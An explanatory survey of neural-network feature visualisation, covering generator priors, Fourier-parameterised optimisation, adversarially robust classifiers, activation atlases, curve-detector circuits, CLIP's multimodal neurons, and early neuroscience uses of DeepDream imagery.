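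The clipping keeps the code close to ones that real photographs produce, and it improved the images substantially.

The two-pixel unit from earlier, a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), shows why this removes noise. Suppose a simple generator turns a single number y into two equal pixels, (y, y). The pixel gradient is (2, −1), so the gradient for y is 2 − 1 = 1, and each step brightens both pixels equally. The pixel gradient also pushes the pixels apart, but that part has no effect because this generator cannot produce unequal pixels.

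Codes from convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments of objects, while codes from fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole picture, gave coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in a convolutional code describes a small patch, so the optimisation has to adjust many patches separately without information about the whole picture, such as whether it contains one robin or four. The best images came from the first fully connected layer. They looked more realistic than those from any earlier method, though Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye and had chosen their settings for image quality. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was.

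With a generator this capable, a realistic picture might reflect the generator more than the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and another 1,000 made from altered copies of the same photographs. For one classifier they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. With the same generator throughout, the images for neurons of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the normal classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours.

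This is good evidence that the generator does not impose normal structure on everything. Further evidence comes from networks trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, which gave recognisable but worse images. Their accuracy on new photographs was 20.2% and 31.5%, instead of 57.4%.

Neither test rules out smaller contributions from the generator. The generator drew human and animal faces badly for neurons inside the network, although an earlier method with hand-written penalties had shown them. The images also got worse as the classifier's design became less like CaffeNet's. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. Both networks classify photographs at least as well as CaffeNet, so the vaguer images do not mean that they learned vaguer features. Nguyen and colleagues mention depth as another possible cause of the worse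 images, because it may weaken the gradient.

They also used the generator on a network that labels human activities in video. The videos optimised for this network did not flow smoothly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network did not use the order of the frames. Shuffling the frames of a real video confirmed this, as it did not substantially change the network's classification.

Olah and colleagues suggest that with a very strong prior, such as a generative model, class probabilities can be a good target after all. From 2023, researchers also used diffusion models as priors.

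### Optimising Fourier coefficients instead of pixels

In 2015 Audun Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. Fine patterns then grow slowly, but nothing removes them, so they still build up if every step reinforces them. In 2016 Mordvintsev similarly evened out the strength of the gradient's coarse and fine parts. Olah and colleagues recognised these methods as preconditioning, which means maximising the same objective in different coordinates.

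The two-pixel unit can illustrate this too. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so suppose the program stores their average, p, and a scaled-down difference, q:

x₁ = p + 0.1q  
x₂ = p − 0.1q

Every pair of pixel values is still possible, unlike with the simple generator. The gradient for p is 2 − 1 = 1, and for q it is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, p rises by 0.1 and q by 0.03. The table compares the result with two ways of stepping in pixels:

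| Step | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Equal change to every pixel | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Gradient in p and q | +0.103 | +0.097 | +0.109 |

All three steps raise the activation, but only the step in p and q keeps the pixels similar. Olah and colleagues found the same on whole images, where changing every pixel by an equal amount increased high frequencies and their version of the p and q coordinates reduced them.

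On a whole image, Fourier coefficients take the place of p and q. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but Fourier coefficients are not, provided that neighbouring pixels are correlated to the same degree everywhere in the image. In photographs, broad waves have much more energy than fine ones. The program therefore stores a number θ_f for each wave and multiplies it by a scale s_f, which is smaller for finer waves, to get the coefficient c_f = s_f θ_f. The scales are set so that, for a typical photograph, the stored numbers would have about equal energy at all frequencies. An ordinary gradient step then changes the coefficient by

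Δc_f = η s_f² ∂a/∂c_f

One factor of s_f comes from the chain rule and the other from converting the stored number back into a coefficient.

Olah and colleagues released their code as a library called Lucid. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) includes a short program, partly adapted from Lucid, that makes s_f inversely proportional to frequency. For an image 128 pixels wide, the broadest horizontal wave has 64 times the scale of the finest, so under plain gradient descent it grows 64² = 4,096 times as fast for the same gradient. Both programs instead use Adam, a form of gradient descent that gives every stored number steps of roughly similar size, which reduces the difference in speed to about 64 times.

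Colours need a separate correction, because a pixel that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue too. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and stored three uncorrelated values per pixel instead. The matrix in ryanholbrook's code shows roughly what they stand for:

| Stored value | Red | Green | Blue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Brightness |
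| Second | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 | Red against blue |
| Third | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Purple against green |

Brightness has the largest numbers, so it changes fastest, and garish colours build up more slowly. ryanholbrook's program produces an image by scaling the stored numbers, converting the waves into pixels, mixing the colours and squeezing each value into the range from 0 to 1. Backpropagation runs through these operations in reverse.

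For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps of Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
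5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

They thought the preconditioned images looked much better and developed faster, but cautioned that a fair comparison is hard because each method needs its own settings. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports a similar benefit for style transfer. Style transfer had worked well almost only with a network design called VGG, but switching from pixels to scaled Fourier coefficients gave attractive results with another network. The program also used random transformations, which many versions of style transfer lack, so the coefficients may not explain all of the improvement.

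Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regulariser. Preconditioning does not move the objective's maxima, but the objective has many local maxima, and a change of coordinates can change which one the ascent reaches. Running ordinary ascent to the end would show whether it arrives at the same kind of image, but it was still slowly improving even after they had increased the number of steps exponentially. Preconditioning did seem to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser turned off, which suggests that it does more than speed up the ascent. The distinction matters less when the ascent stops at 2,560 steps, because fine waves have had less chance to grow and the result resembles that of a penalty either way.

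Other ways of storing an image add information, such as an opacity for each pixel. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes optimising such images with a new random background behind them at each step. The objective is the activation multiplied by one minus the average opacity. This rewards transparency, so areas that hardly affect the activation should become transparent. The areas that stay opaque should therefore show which parts of the image matter most, which an ordinary optimised image cannot do.

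### Several different images of one unit

A readable image can still mislead if it shows only one of the things a unit responds to, as with the dog's head produced by a unit that turned out to respond mainly to fur. Earlier researchers had used real photographs to produce varied images. One group clustered the training images by their activations and optimised a separate image for each cluster. Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images at once and added a diversity term that favours differences between them.

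The term uses the Gram matrix, which also measures style in style transfer. For one image and one layer, its entries are

G_zw = Σ_{i,j} a(i, j, z) · a(i, j, w)

where a(i, j, z) is the activation of channel z at row i and column j. Each entry measures how strongly two channels are active in the same places. For a set of images with Gram matrices G_m, the diversity term is

C = − Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} (G_m · G_n) / (‖G_m‖ ‖G_n‖)

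The fraction compares the two matrices as lists of numbers and is 1 if the lists have the same proportions. For activations that are never negative, it is 0 if the lists have no nonzero entries in common. The program maximises C together with the usual objective.

Consider a layer with two channels and two positions:

| Image | Activations at the two positions | Gram matrix, row by row | Similarity to image A |
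|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 2) and (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 |

Images A and B contain the same pattern in different places, so summing over positions gives the same result for both. Moving an eye from left to right therefore doesn't improve the score, and the images have to contain different combinations of features.

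For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, this produced several types of ball. But pushing the images to differ can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and it does not separate the possibilities cleanly. Nothing in the optimisation ensures that one image shows a football and another a tennis ball. Clusters of real photographs can separate the possibilities more naturally, though they may be less useful for predicting how the network responds to unfamiliar images.

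### Animating one feature into another

An image can also be optimised for two units together. Olah and colleagues combined a unit for mosaics with one for black-and-white pictures and got a black-and-white mosaic. Simply adding two activations often fails, according to Nguyen and colleagues, because the unit that is easier to activate takes over. A picture meant to combine a bell pepper and a candle might contain only the pepper. They subtracted a penalty for the difference between the two activations:

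a₁ + a₂ − λ‖y‖ − γ|a₁ − a₂|

An image optimised for both the gazelle and brambling classes showed a brambling, a small bird, with horns. One optimised for both lobster and candle showed people eating lobster, an aspect of the lobster class that an image optimised for lobster alone might not show.

To turn one feature into another gradually, one can optimise a series of frames with the objective

(1 − t) a₁ + t a₂

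where t rises from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last. If each frame starts from its own noise, though, eyes and other landmarks appear in different places. Played as an animation, the frames jump about, and these jumps hide the smaller changes caused by t.

The solution in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* is to store part of the image only once for all the frames. Frame k is

P_k = σ(U_k + S)

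where U_k belongs to that frame alone, S is shared, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it mostly affects the layout, and each U_k can add its own detail.

The article explains the effect with two numbers, x and y, that each minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)², which has equally good minima at 1 and −1. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = −0.1, gradient descent on each number separately takes x to 1 and y to −1. The result changes if the numbers share a component s, so that x = u₁ + s and y = u₂ + s. The gradient for s is the sum of the gradients for x and y, and the slope is steeper at x to begin with, so s rises and pulls y upwards. After three steps of size 0.05, x is about 0.89 and y about 0.04, and both then settle at 1.

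The solution with x = 1 and y = −1 still exists and is just as good, but fewer starting points lead to it. Similarly, sharing makes frames with matching layouts more likely without changing what counts as a good frame. The published animations also used an explicit penalty for differences between adjacent frames, similar to the temporal loss for video. That penalty changes the objective, so some of the smoothness comes from outside the network.

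### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples

All these methods alter the image or the way the program searches for it. In 2019, a group at MIT obtained recognisable images with almost none of them, by changing how the network was trained. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used adversarial training, which minimises

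E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, c) ]

where x is a training photograph, c its label, L the loss and θ the weights. For each photograph, the program first looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph.

They set ε to 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and searched for δ in seven gradient steps. A change of this size, spread evenly over an image 224 pixels square, shifts each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255. For changes this small, the loss can rise by roughly ε times the length of its gradient. Adversarial training therefore discourages weights that let many faint changes add up to a large effect.

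Engstrom and colleagues then visualised units in the layer just before the class scores, using 200 plain gradient steps per image with no blur, jitter, Fourier coefficients or generator. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the activation rose easily, but the image often still looked like its starting point or had patterns that were hard to make out. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same procedure produced recognisable features such as stripes or red limbs. A given unit produced the same feature from different photographs and from noise, and the test photographs that activated it most showed that feature too.

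Even with regularisation, images from ordinary networks were much harder to recognise than those from adversarially trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues found this when they used jitter and rotation to make images from VGG16, the ordinary network whose images they thought looked best. In GoogLeNet's corresponding layer, even the images that Olah and colleagues had made with Fourier coefficients showed no consistent concepts. These comparisons rest on the researchers' own judgement of the pictures.

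They also tried inversion, changing one photograph until its activations in this layer matched those of a second, target photograph. With the ordinary network, they could get close to the target's activations while the first photograph still looked almost unchanged. Getting close with the adversarially trained network required a large change, and the result looked like the target.

Both networks had the same architecture, including strided convolutions and pooling, and the ascent was the same. These layers put fine patterns into the gradient, but they cannot alone make the images unreadable. Much of the noise must come from what the ordinary network learned. Because this noise helps raise the network's activations, a regulariser that removes it also hides part of what the network responds to.

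Other experiments varied the training. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that searching for δ in a single step produced recognisable features, only slightly less complex than those from seven steps. *MAGIC* (2022) reported that the gradient itself becomes more structured as ε increases.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images are based entirely on the model, with no bias added during visualisation. That is fair, but the bias has moved into training. By choosing which small changes the network should ignore, they made it more similar to human vision, as they say themselves. The result is a different classifier, and a less accurate one:

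| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial training | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Its images are therefore evidence about the adversarially trained network. An ordinary network may have no corresponding unit, and if it does, the images do not show what that unit responds to.

The same group used such classifiers to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They maximised a class score from random starting images that matched the average colours and layout of that class, so some of the realism came from the starting point. Their pictures scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time,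 and 331.9 for real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can make other classifiers overconfident too.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a network learns the right feature. Researchers trained classifiers on only horses and zebras to translate images of horses into zebras. The translation failed with a classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They associate this failure with classifiers relying on the background instead of the animal.

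## What researchers inferred about vision models from the images (2017 to 2021)

### From edges to objects

By 2017, random transformations and Fourier coefficients had made it practical to produce a readable image for every channel in GoogLeNet. Researchers could then make claims about the network as a whole. The best-known claim is that the network works up from simple features to complex ones. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* sorts the images by depth into edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. It also claims that the network uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects.

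The images are good evidence for the order of the stages, although the network's design partly determines that order. A unit in an early layer has a small receptive field, so it could not respond to a whole dog even if training favoured it. The stages also overlap. By the end of module 3b, some units respond to eyes and, crudely, to very small heads. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2017, when they found units that detect nameable things in the middle layers of most of the networks they examined, although the proportion of such units varied widely.

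The images are much weaker evidence of how a network computes its features. If one unit's image shows a texture and another's shows an edge, only the weights between the units can show whether one receives input from the other. Researchers did not examine those weights closely until the Circuits project of 2020.

Researchers disagreed about whether the units detect parts and objects. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the Circuits project, many researchers took meaningful units almost for granted, while others thought that networks respond mainly to texture and that the supposed object detectors were mistakes. The essay adds that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that is highly correlated with an object.

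### Fur, foxes and cars

Unit 143 in layer mixed4a is an example of this confusion. It appeared to detect dog heads but turned out to respond mainly to fur. The optimised images without eyes showed that the unit doesn't need eyes to respond. If it detects fur texture, it should also respond to things that look like fur but have no head. The photographs tested this, and the unit did respond to a spoon with a fur-like texture.

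*Feature Visualization* assesses this evidence by visual inspection. The evidence rules out a strict dog-head detector but does not show how much the eyes contribute. Researchers could measure that by erasing the eyes from photographs of dogs and recording how much the activation drops.

Olah and colleagues describe unit 55 in layer mixed4e as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its diverse optimised images showed cats, foxes and cars. Photographs with the same mix of subjects also activate the unit, which suggests that the mix isn't produced by the diversity term, though that term is known to introduce unrelated details. The researchers rejected the idea that the unit detects some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork as separate things.

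A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is polysemantic. A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because the two views look different but show the same kind of thing.

Polysemantic units are a serious problem for explaining a network unit by unit. If one unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can interpret separately.

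### Directions in activation space

If a single unit can mix several meanings, a combination of units might separate them. *Feature Visualization* treats a layer's activations as coordinates in an "activation space", with one dimension per unit. At any one position in the image, module 4c has 512 channels and so a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of weights v, and the response along it is a weighted sum of the activations h:

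h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

A single unit corresponds to the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for all others. Activation maximisation works for any direction because a weighted sum of unit activations also has a gradient.

Suppose a layer has only two units. A cat produces activations of (3, 3) and a car produces (3, 0).

| Direction | Response to cat | Response to car |
|---|---|---|
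| (1, 0), the first unit | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1), the second unit | 3 | 0 |
| (1, −1), the first minus the second | 0 | 3 |

The first unit is polysemantic, so an image optimised for it could show either subject. The difference between the two units responds only to cars, so an image optimised for that difference, the direction (1, −1), should show a car.

Studies disagreed about whether individual units are more meaningful than random directions. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful, but in 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that units were interpretable more often. When they rotated the space, replacing every unit with a mixture of units, the interpretability disappeared but the network could still tell classes apart. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than units. Its published examples of random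 directions are hand-picked, so they show that interpretable ones exist but not how common they are. It also reports having "almost no clue" how to select good directions.

Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for polysemantic units in the weights. A unit in module 4c detects cars, responding to car windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

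The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them together again, so the mixture can't simply be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues believe that this mixing, called superposition, saves units. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. As long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, later layers can determine which one was present. The weights show that the mixing happens, but this explanation for it remained a hypothesis.

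### Attaching the images to a real photograph

An optimised image shows what can activate a unit, but not whether the unit affected a particular decision. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a Google Open Source blog post announcing their next article, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan described this as the important thing missing from the previous year's work.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines optimised images with measurements from one photograph. Its simplest tool, the semantic dictionary, sorts the units by their activation at one position in the photograph. It then shows each unit's optimised image beside its activation value, so a reader sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of "unit 538".

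A second tool, the activation grid, optimises one image for the combined activations at each position. These images form a mosaic laid out like the photograph. Scaling each tile by the size of its activations shows where the network responded strongly.

To estimate a unit's effect on a class, the article multiplies its activation by the gradient of the class logit:

attribution of unit k to class c = a_k × ∂S_c/∂a_k

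If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4, and the logit for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in that activation, the unit's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A unit with an activation of 10 but a gradient of 0.01 has an attribution of only 0.1. In the article's main example, a photograph of a Labrador, floppy-ear units raised the network's score for "Labrador retriever".

A layer has too many activations to show them all. For one photograph, module 4d produces 103,488 numbers, one for each of 528 channels at each of 14 × 14 positions. The article therefore uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates this table as the sum of a few groups. Each group has one list of how active it is at each position and another of how much each channel contributes to it. Six groups, for example, would need only 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers. The groups are calculated for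 one photograph, so another photograph needs new ones.

In all these displays, the optimised image serves as a label. If the label is wrong, as "dog's head" would have been for unit 143, the explanation is misleading even when every number is correct. The article acknowledges this concern. It responds that the images were optimised without a learned prior, and that the researchers also examined diverse images and photographs across a range of activations. But the researchers chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons they didn't know, so their success may not carry over to other networks.

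The attributions are only approximate, because the formula treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The score is 6, but the formula attributes 6 to each unit, for a total of 12. This matters little between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. It matters more between distant layers, although the paper reports that attributions to high-level features were more consistent than attributions to pixels. The maps of positions also needed smoothing to remove the checkerboard patterns that pooling leaves in the gradient. A direct test of the Labrador explanation would be to switch off the floppy-ear units and measure how far the score falls.

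### The Activation Atlas

A display built from one photograph can't give an overview of a network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made one from a million photographs:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet as far as the chosen layer.
2. From each image, keep the activations at one random position, avoiding the edges. For module 4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
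3. Use UMAP, a method that places similar lists close together, to arrange them on a flat map.
4. Lay a grid over the map and average all the lists that fall into each cell.
5. Optimise an image for each average.
6. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, averaged over the cell.

For step 5, the usual objective h · v has a drawback. It rewards any large response along v, even if the activations as a whole point somewhere else. The atlas therefore uses

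(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which multiplies the ordinary objective by a measure of how closely the two directions agree, raised to the power n. Let v be (1, 1), and compare activations of (2, 2), which point the same way, with (5, 0), which don't. The ordinary objective prefers (5, 0), by 5 to 4. With n = 1, the score for (5, 0) drops to about 3.5 and (2, 2) wins with 4.

Animal heads lie in one corner of the map for module 4c. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground that gradually turns into beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Many water cells support classes such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although their images show no animals. The network therefore seems to use the background as evidence for the animal.

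Comparing layers shows in more detail how features progress from edges to objects. In module 4c, sand and water appear in separate places, and both support the class "sandbar". In module 5b, a single cell combines them. For "fireboat", module 4d has separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The windows on their own support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat".

Averaging can mislead. If a cell contains the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) from two photographs, their average is (2, 2), and the image will show a blend that neither photograph produced. A badly chosen grid can also hide features. Paths that look smooth on the flat map, such as the one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original activation space. Carter and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering, which guarantees that each average lies near real activations, but preferred the grid partly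 because the images looked better.

The most useful results came from comparing the cells that support two similar classes. Some of the differences made no sense as descriptions of the objects:

| Classes compared | Unexpected feature | Supports | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel and scuba diver | Something round, shiny and metallic | Scuba diver, and even more strongly steam locomotive | It resembles an air tank |
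| Grey whale and great white shark | Red stitching on white | Great white shark, and even more strongly baseball | It resembles teeth and a pink mouth |
| Frying pan and wok | Noodles | Wok, and also carbonara | Woks may appear with noodles more often in the training data |

Carter and colleagues tested these hypotheses by pasting objects into photographs. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and adding a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan had less effect. Noodles had also been closer to the middle of the map, between the two classes.

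Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five images, or about half if the program could choose the best corner and size. The researchers also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover part of the object.

The pasting experiments are much stronger evidence than the atlas because they change a photograph and measure the result. They confirm that a baseball counts towards "shark" in this network. They don't show how common such errors are, since Carter and colleagues picked the comparisons by eye, tested one network and noted that many comparisons reveal no such errors. Adversarial patches made by optimisation work far more reliably than pasted objects. The atlas was valuable for choosing which objects to try.

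### Testing a family of curve detectors

Circuits instead studied a few units in great detail. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten units in layer mixed3b. Curves made a good test case because they are simple enough to draw on demand but more complex than edges, which almost everyone agreed networks detect.

The optimised image for each unit showed a curve at a particular angle, with contrasting colours on its two sides. Images optimised to differ from one another still showed curves, so the units did not look polysemantic. The images also contained unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers considered explanations including wheel spokes, clock markings and a side effect of how the network computes curves, but couldn't decide between them.

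Olah and colleagues take the optimised images as evidence that curves cause the units to activate. But a unit that responds strongly to curves could also respond weakly to something else, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones.

Cammarata and colleagues examined unit 379 across its whole range. Its average value before ReLU was about −200, and it was active in only 11% of cases. Many of its strongest activations came from clocks, so someone looking only at photographs might have taken it for a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches, sampled evenly across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and patches without a curve.

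The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but most patches that activated the unit did so weakly. To decide how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases, 500 in 1% and zero otherwise. The weak activations contribute 0.9 to the average and the strong ones contribute 5, so the rare strong activations account for about 85% of the unit's total output.

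By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of unit 379's output. The other 45% came from patches in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The researchers attribute these to labelling errors and occasional misfires. As evidence, they optimised an image for the earlier units that contributed to the activation, and this second visualisation revealed faint curves in many of the patches. They even suggest that the unit detects curves better than a person does. This is possible, but the argument is partly circular, because it uses the network's own activations to correct a human label that was supposed to check the network.

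Drawings and rotated photographs avoid that problem, because the experimenter knows exactly what is in them:

| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| Photographs that activate one curve unit, rotated in small steps | That unit's activation fades while that of the next unit in the family rises |
| Drawn curves of different radii and angles | Up to 24 standard deviations above the average, with a wide tolerance for radius but not for angle |
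| Curves with different colours or fillings | The unit still responds |
| Two straight lines meeting in a corner | A weaker response, mainly when one line follows the preferred curve |
| Corners rounded off in steps | A stronger response as the shape gets closer to a curve |

The unit responds to a plain drawn curve, which contains no clock, so it doesn't need clocks to activate. The drawings also showed that tiny changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are less stable than the smooth optimised images suggest.

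The family also had gaps at some angles, where none of the ten units responded strongly. Units that respond to two different curves covered part of the range. Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors that fill these gaps, which are directions in activation space rather than single units.

Outside the Circuits project, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied single units the way a physiologist studies brain cells. Their paper, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, reports that many units were selective for the curvature of an outline wherever it appeared, so the case for curve detectors doesn't depend on optimised images.

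Even with this much evidence, distinguishing one feature from another can take judgement. Unit 406 in mixed4a appeared to detect curves facing upwards, but it also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the unit is better described as detecting tilted circles.

### Reading and rebuilding the weights

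The experiments above all probe a unit from outside. The Circuits work also examined how earlier units produce its activation. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of units, or directions, together with the weights that connect them.

An earlier curve unit connects to a unit in the main curve family through a 5×5 block of weights. If both units respond most strongly to curves at the same angle, the positive weights in the block form a curve, so the later unit's activation rises when the earlier unit detects short pieces along a longer curve. If the earlier unit responds most strongly to the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. Across the family, the whole pattern rotates to match the angle of each unit.

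Earlier descriptions of a progression from edges to objects had assumed a mechanism, and this was evidence for it. Detectors for lines and small curves feed detectors for larger curves, which feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The account is incomplete because many small weights have no known role. The displayed blocks also multiply two successive layers and leave out a ReLU between them.

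In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then used this account to build a replacement for GoogLeNet's curve detectors. They set the roughly 50,000 weights of a small network by hand, without copying them from GoogLeNet, which is a demanding test of whether people understand the method well enough to reproduce it. On drawn curves with a range of radii and angles, the artificial units behaved much like the real ones. They coped less well with colours and textures, so the account explains how the units respond to the shape of curves better than it explains the rest of their behaviour.

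A network's weights can reveal structure that even a good optimised image doesn't show, as in a circuit for dogs' heads. The image for one unit mixes views from several sides, so its geometry is one that no real dog could have. The weights suggest that, over several layers, the network has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, each of which suppresses the other, and that a later unit responds to both. The image alone would also fit a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues planned to test the two-pathway account by editing the weights, but the essay doesn't include the result.

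The images led to at least one unexpected discovery. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. In hindsight, these units seem useful for finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Because the researchers had not expected them, it is less likely that they were only reading familiar ideas into the pictures.

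Olah and colleagues also proposed that different networks learn the same features, which they called universality. They had seen curve and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on Places instead of ImageNet. They described this evidence as anecdotal. Similar images suggest that two networks share a circuit, but showing this would also require finding the same pattern of weights in both.

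### Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions, whereas the networks described so far had learned from fixed lists of categories. It has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar outputs when a picture and a caption belong together.

Gabriel Goh and colleagues used optimised images and dataset examples to study the image network, and found units that respond to a subject in several forms, which they called multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and a picture of the written word "spider", as well as to other heroes and villains from the comics and films. A unit for positive feelings responds to pictures of the words "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias".

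An optimised image can combine a costume and lettering, but it can't show whether either alone would activate the unit. Testing that takes separate inputs, such as a sketch without words and a word on its own. Even then, a broad response leaves it unclear what the unit represents. A unit that responds to Spider-Man, his enemies and the word "spider" could equally be called a unit for Spider-Man or for everything associated with him. Other units had troubling associations, such as an immigration unit that responded to Latin America and a terrorism unit that responded to the Middle East.

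Because CLIP responded to written words, researchers tested whether writing could change how it labelled pictures. The model correctly labelled a Granny Smith apple, but when they attached a piece of paper reading "iPod", it labelled the picture "iPod" with near certainty. Stanislav Fort tried the reverse on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by adding the correct class to each one as a handwritten label. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

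These experiments show that written words strongly affect CLIP's output, which the images alone could not show. CLIP may still have detected the apple, because it classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of short captions, and a caption that names only an iPod or only an apple leaves out part of the picture. More suitable captions greatly reduced the errors. Fort also found that changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice could override the label, and that adding a new label could then override that change.

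Goh and colleagues did not find a unit for everything CLIP can do. CLIP can often identify whether a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which part of the city. But they could not find a San Francisco unit, or any sign that the network combines units for "California" and "city" to identify it.

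## Showing the images to human and animal brains (2017 to 2025)

In 2017, neuroscientists began showing DeepDream videos and optimised images to people and animals. Some played the videos to volunteers to imitate the visual effects of psychedelic drugs. Others used a network that modelled part of the brain to optimise images, then checked whether real brain cells responded as the model predicted.

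### The Hallucination Machine

Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, affects much more than vision, so it is hard to tell which of its effects come from the visual hallucinations alone. Suzuki and colleagues built a virtual-reality system, the Hallucination Machine, to simulate similar hallucinations without a drug. They filmed the University of Sussex campus with a panoramic camera at 16 frames per second and ran DeepDream on every frame, amplifying a layer in module 4d. Viewers wore a headset and turned their heads to look around.

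Twelve people watched both the altered video and the original, in an order that varied between participants. After each video, they rated their experience on 17 scales from a questionnaire about altered states of consciousness. Suzuki and colleagues compared these ratings with those from an earlier study of 15 people who had received psilocybin intravenously.

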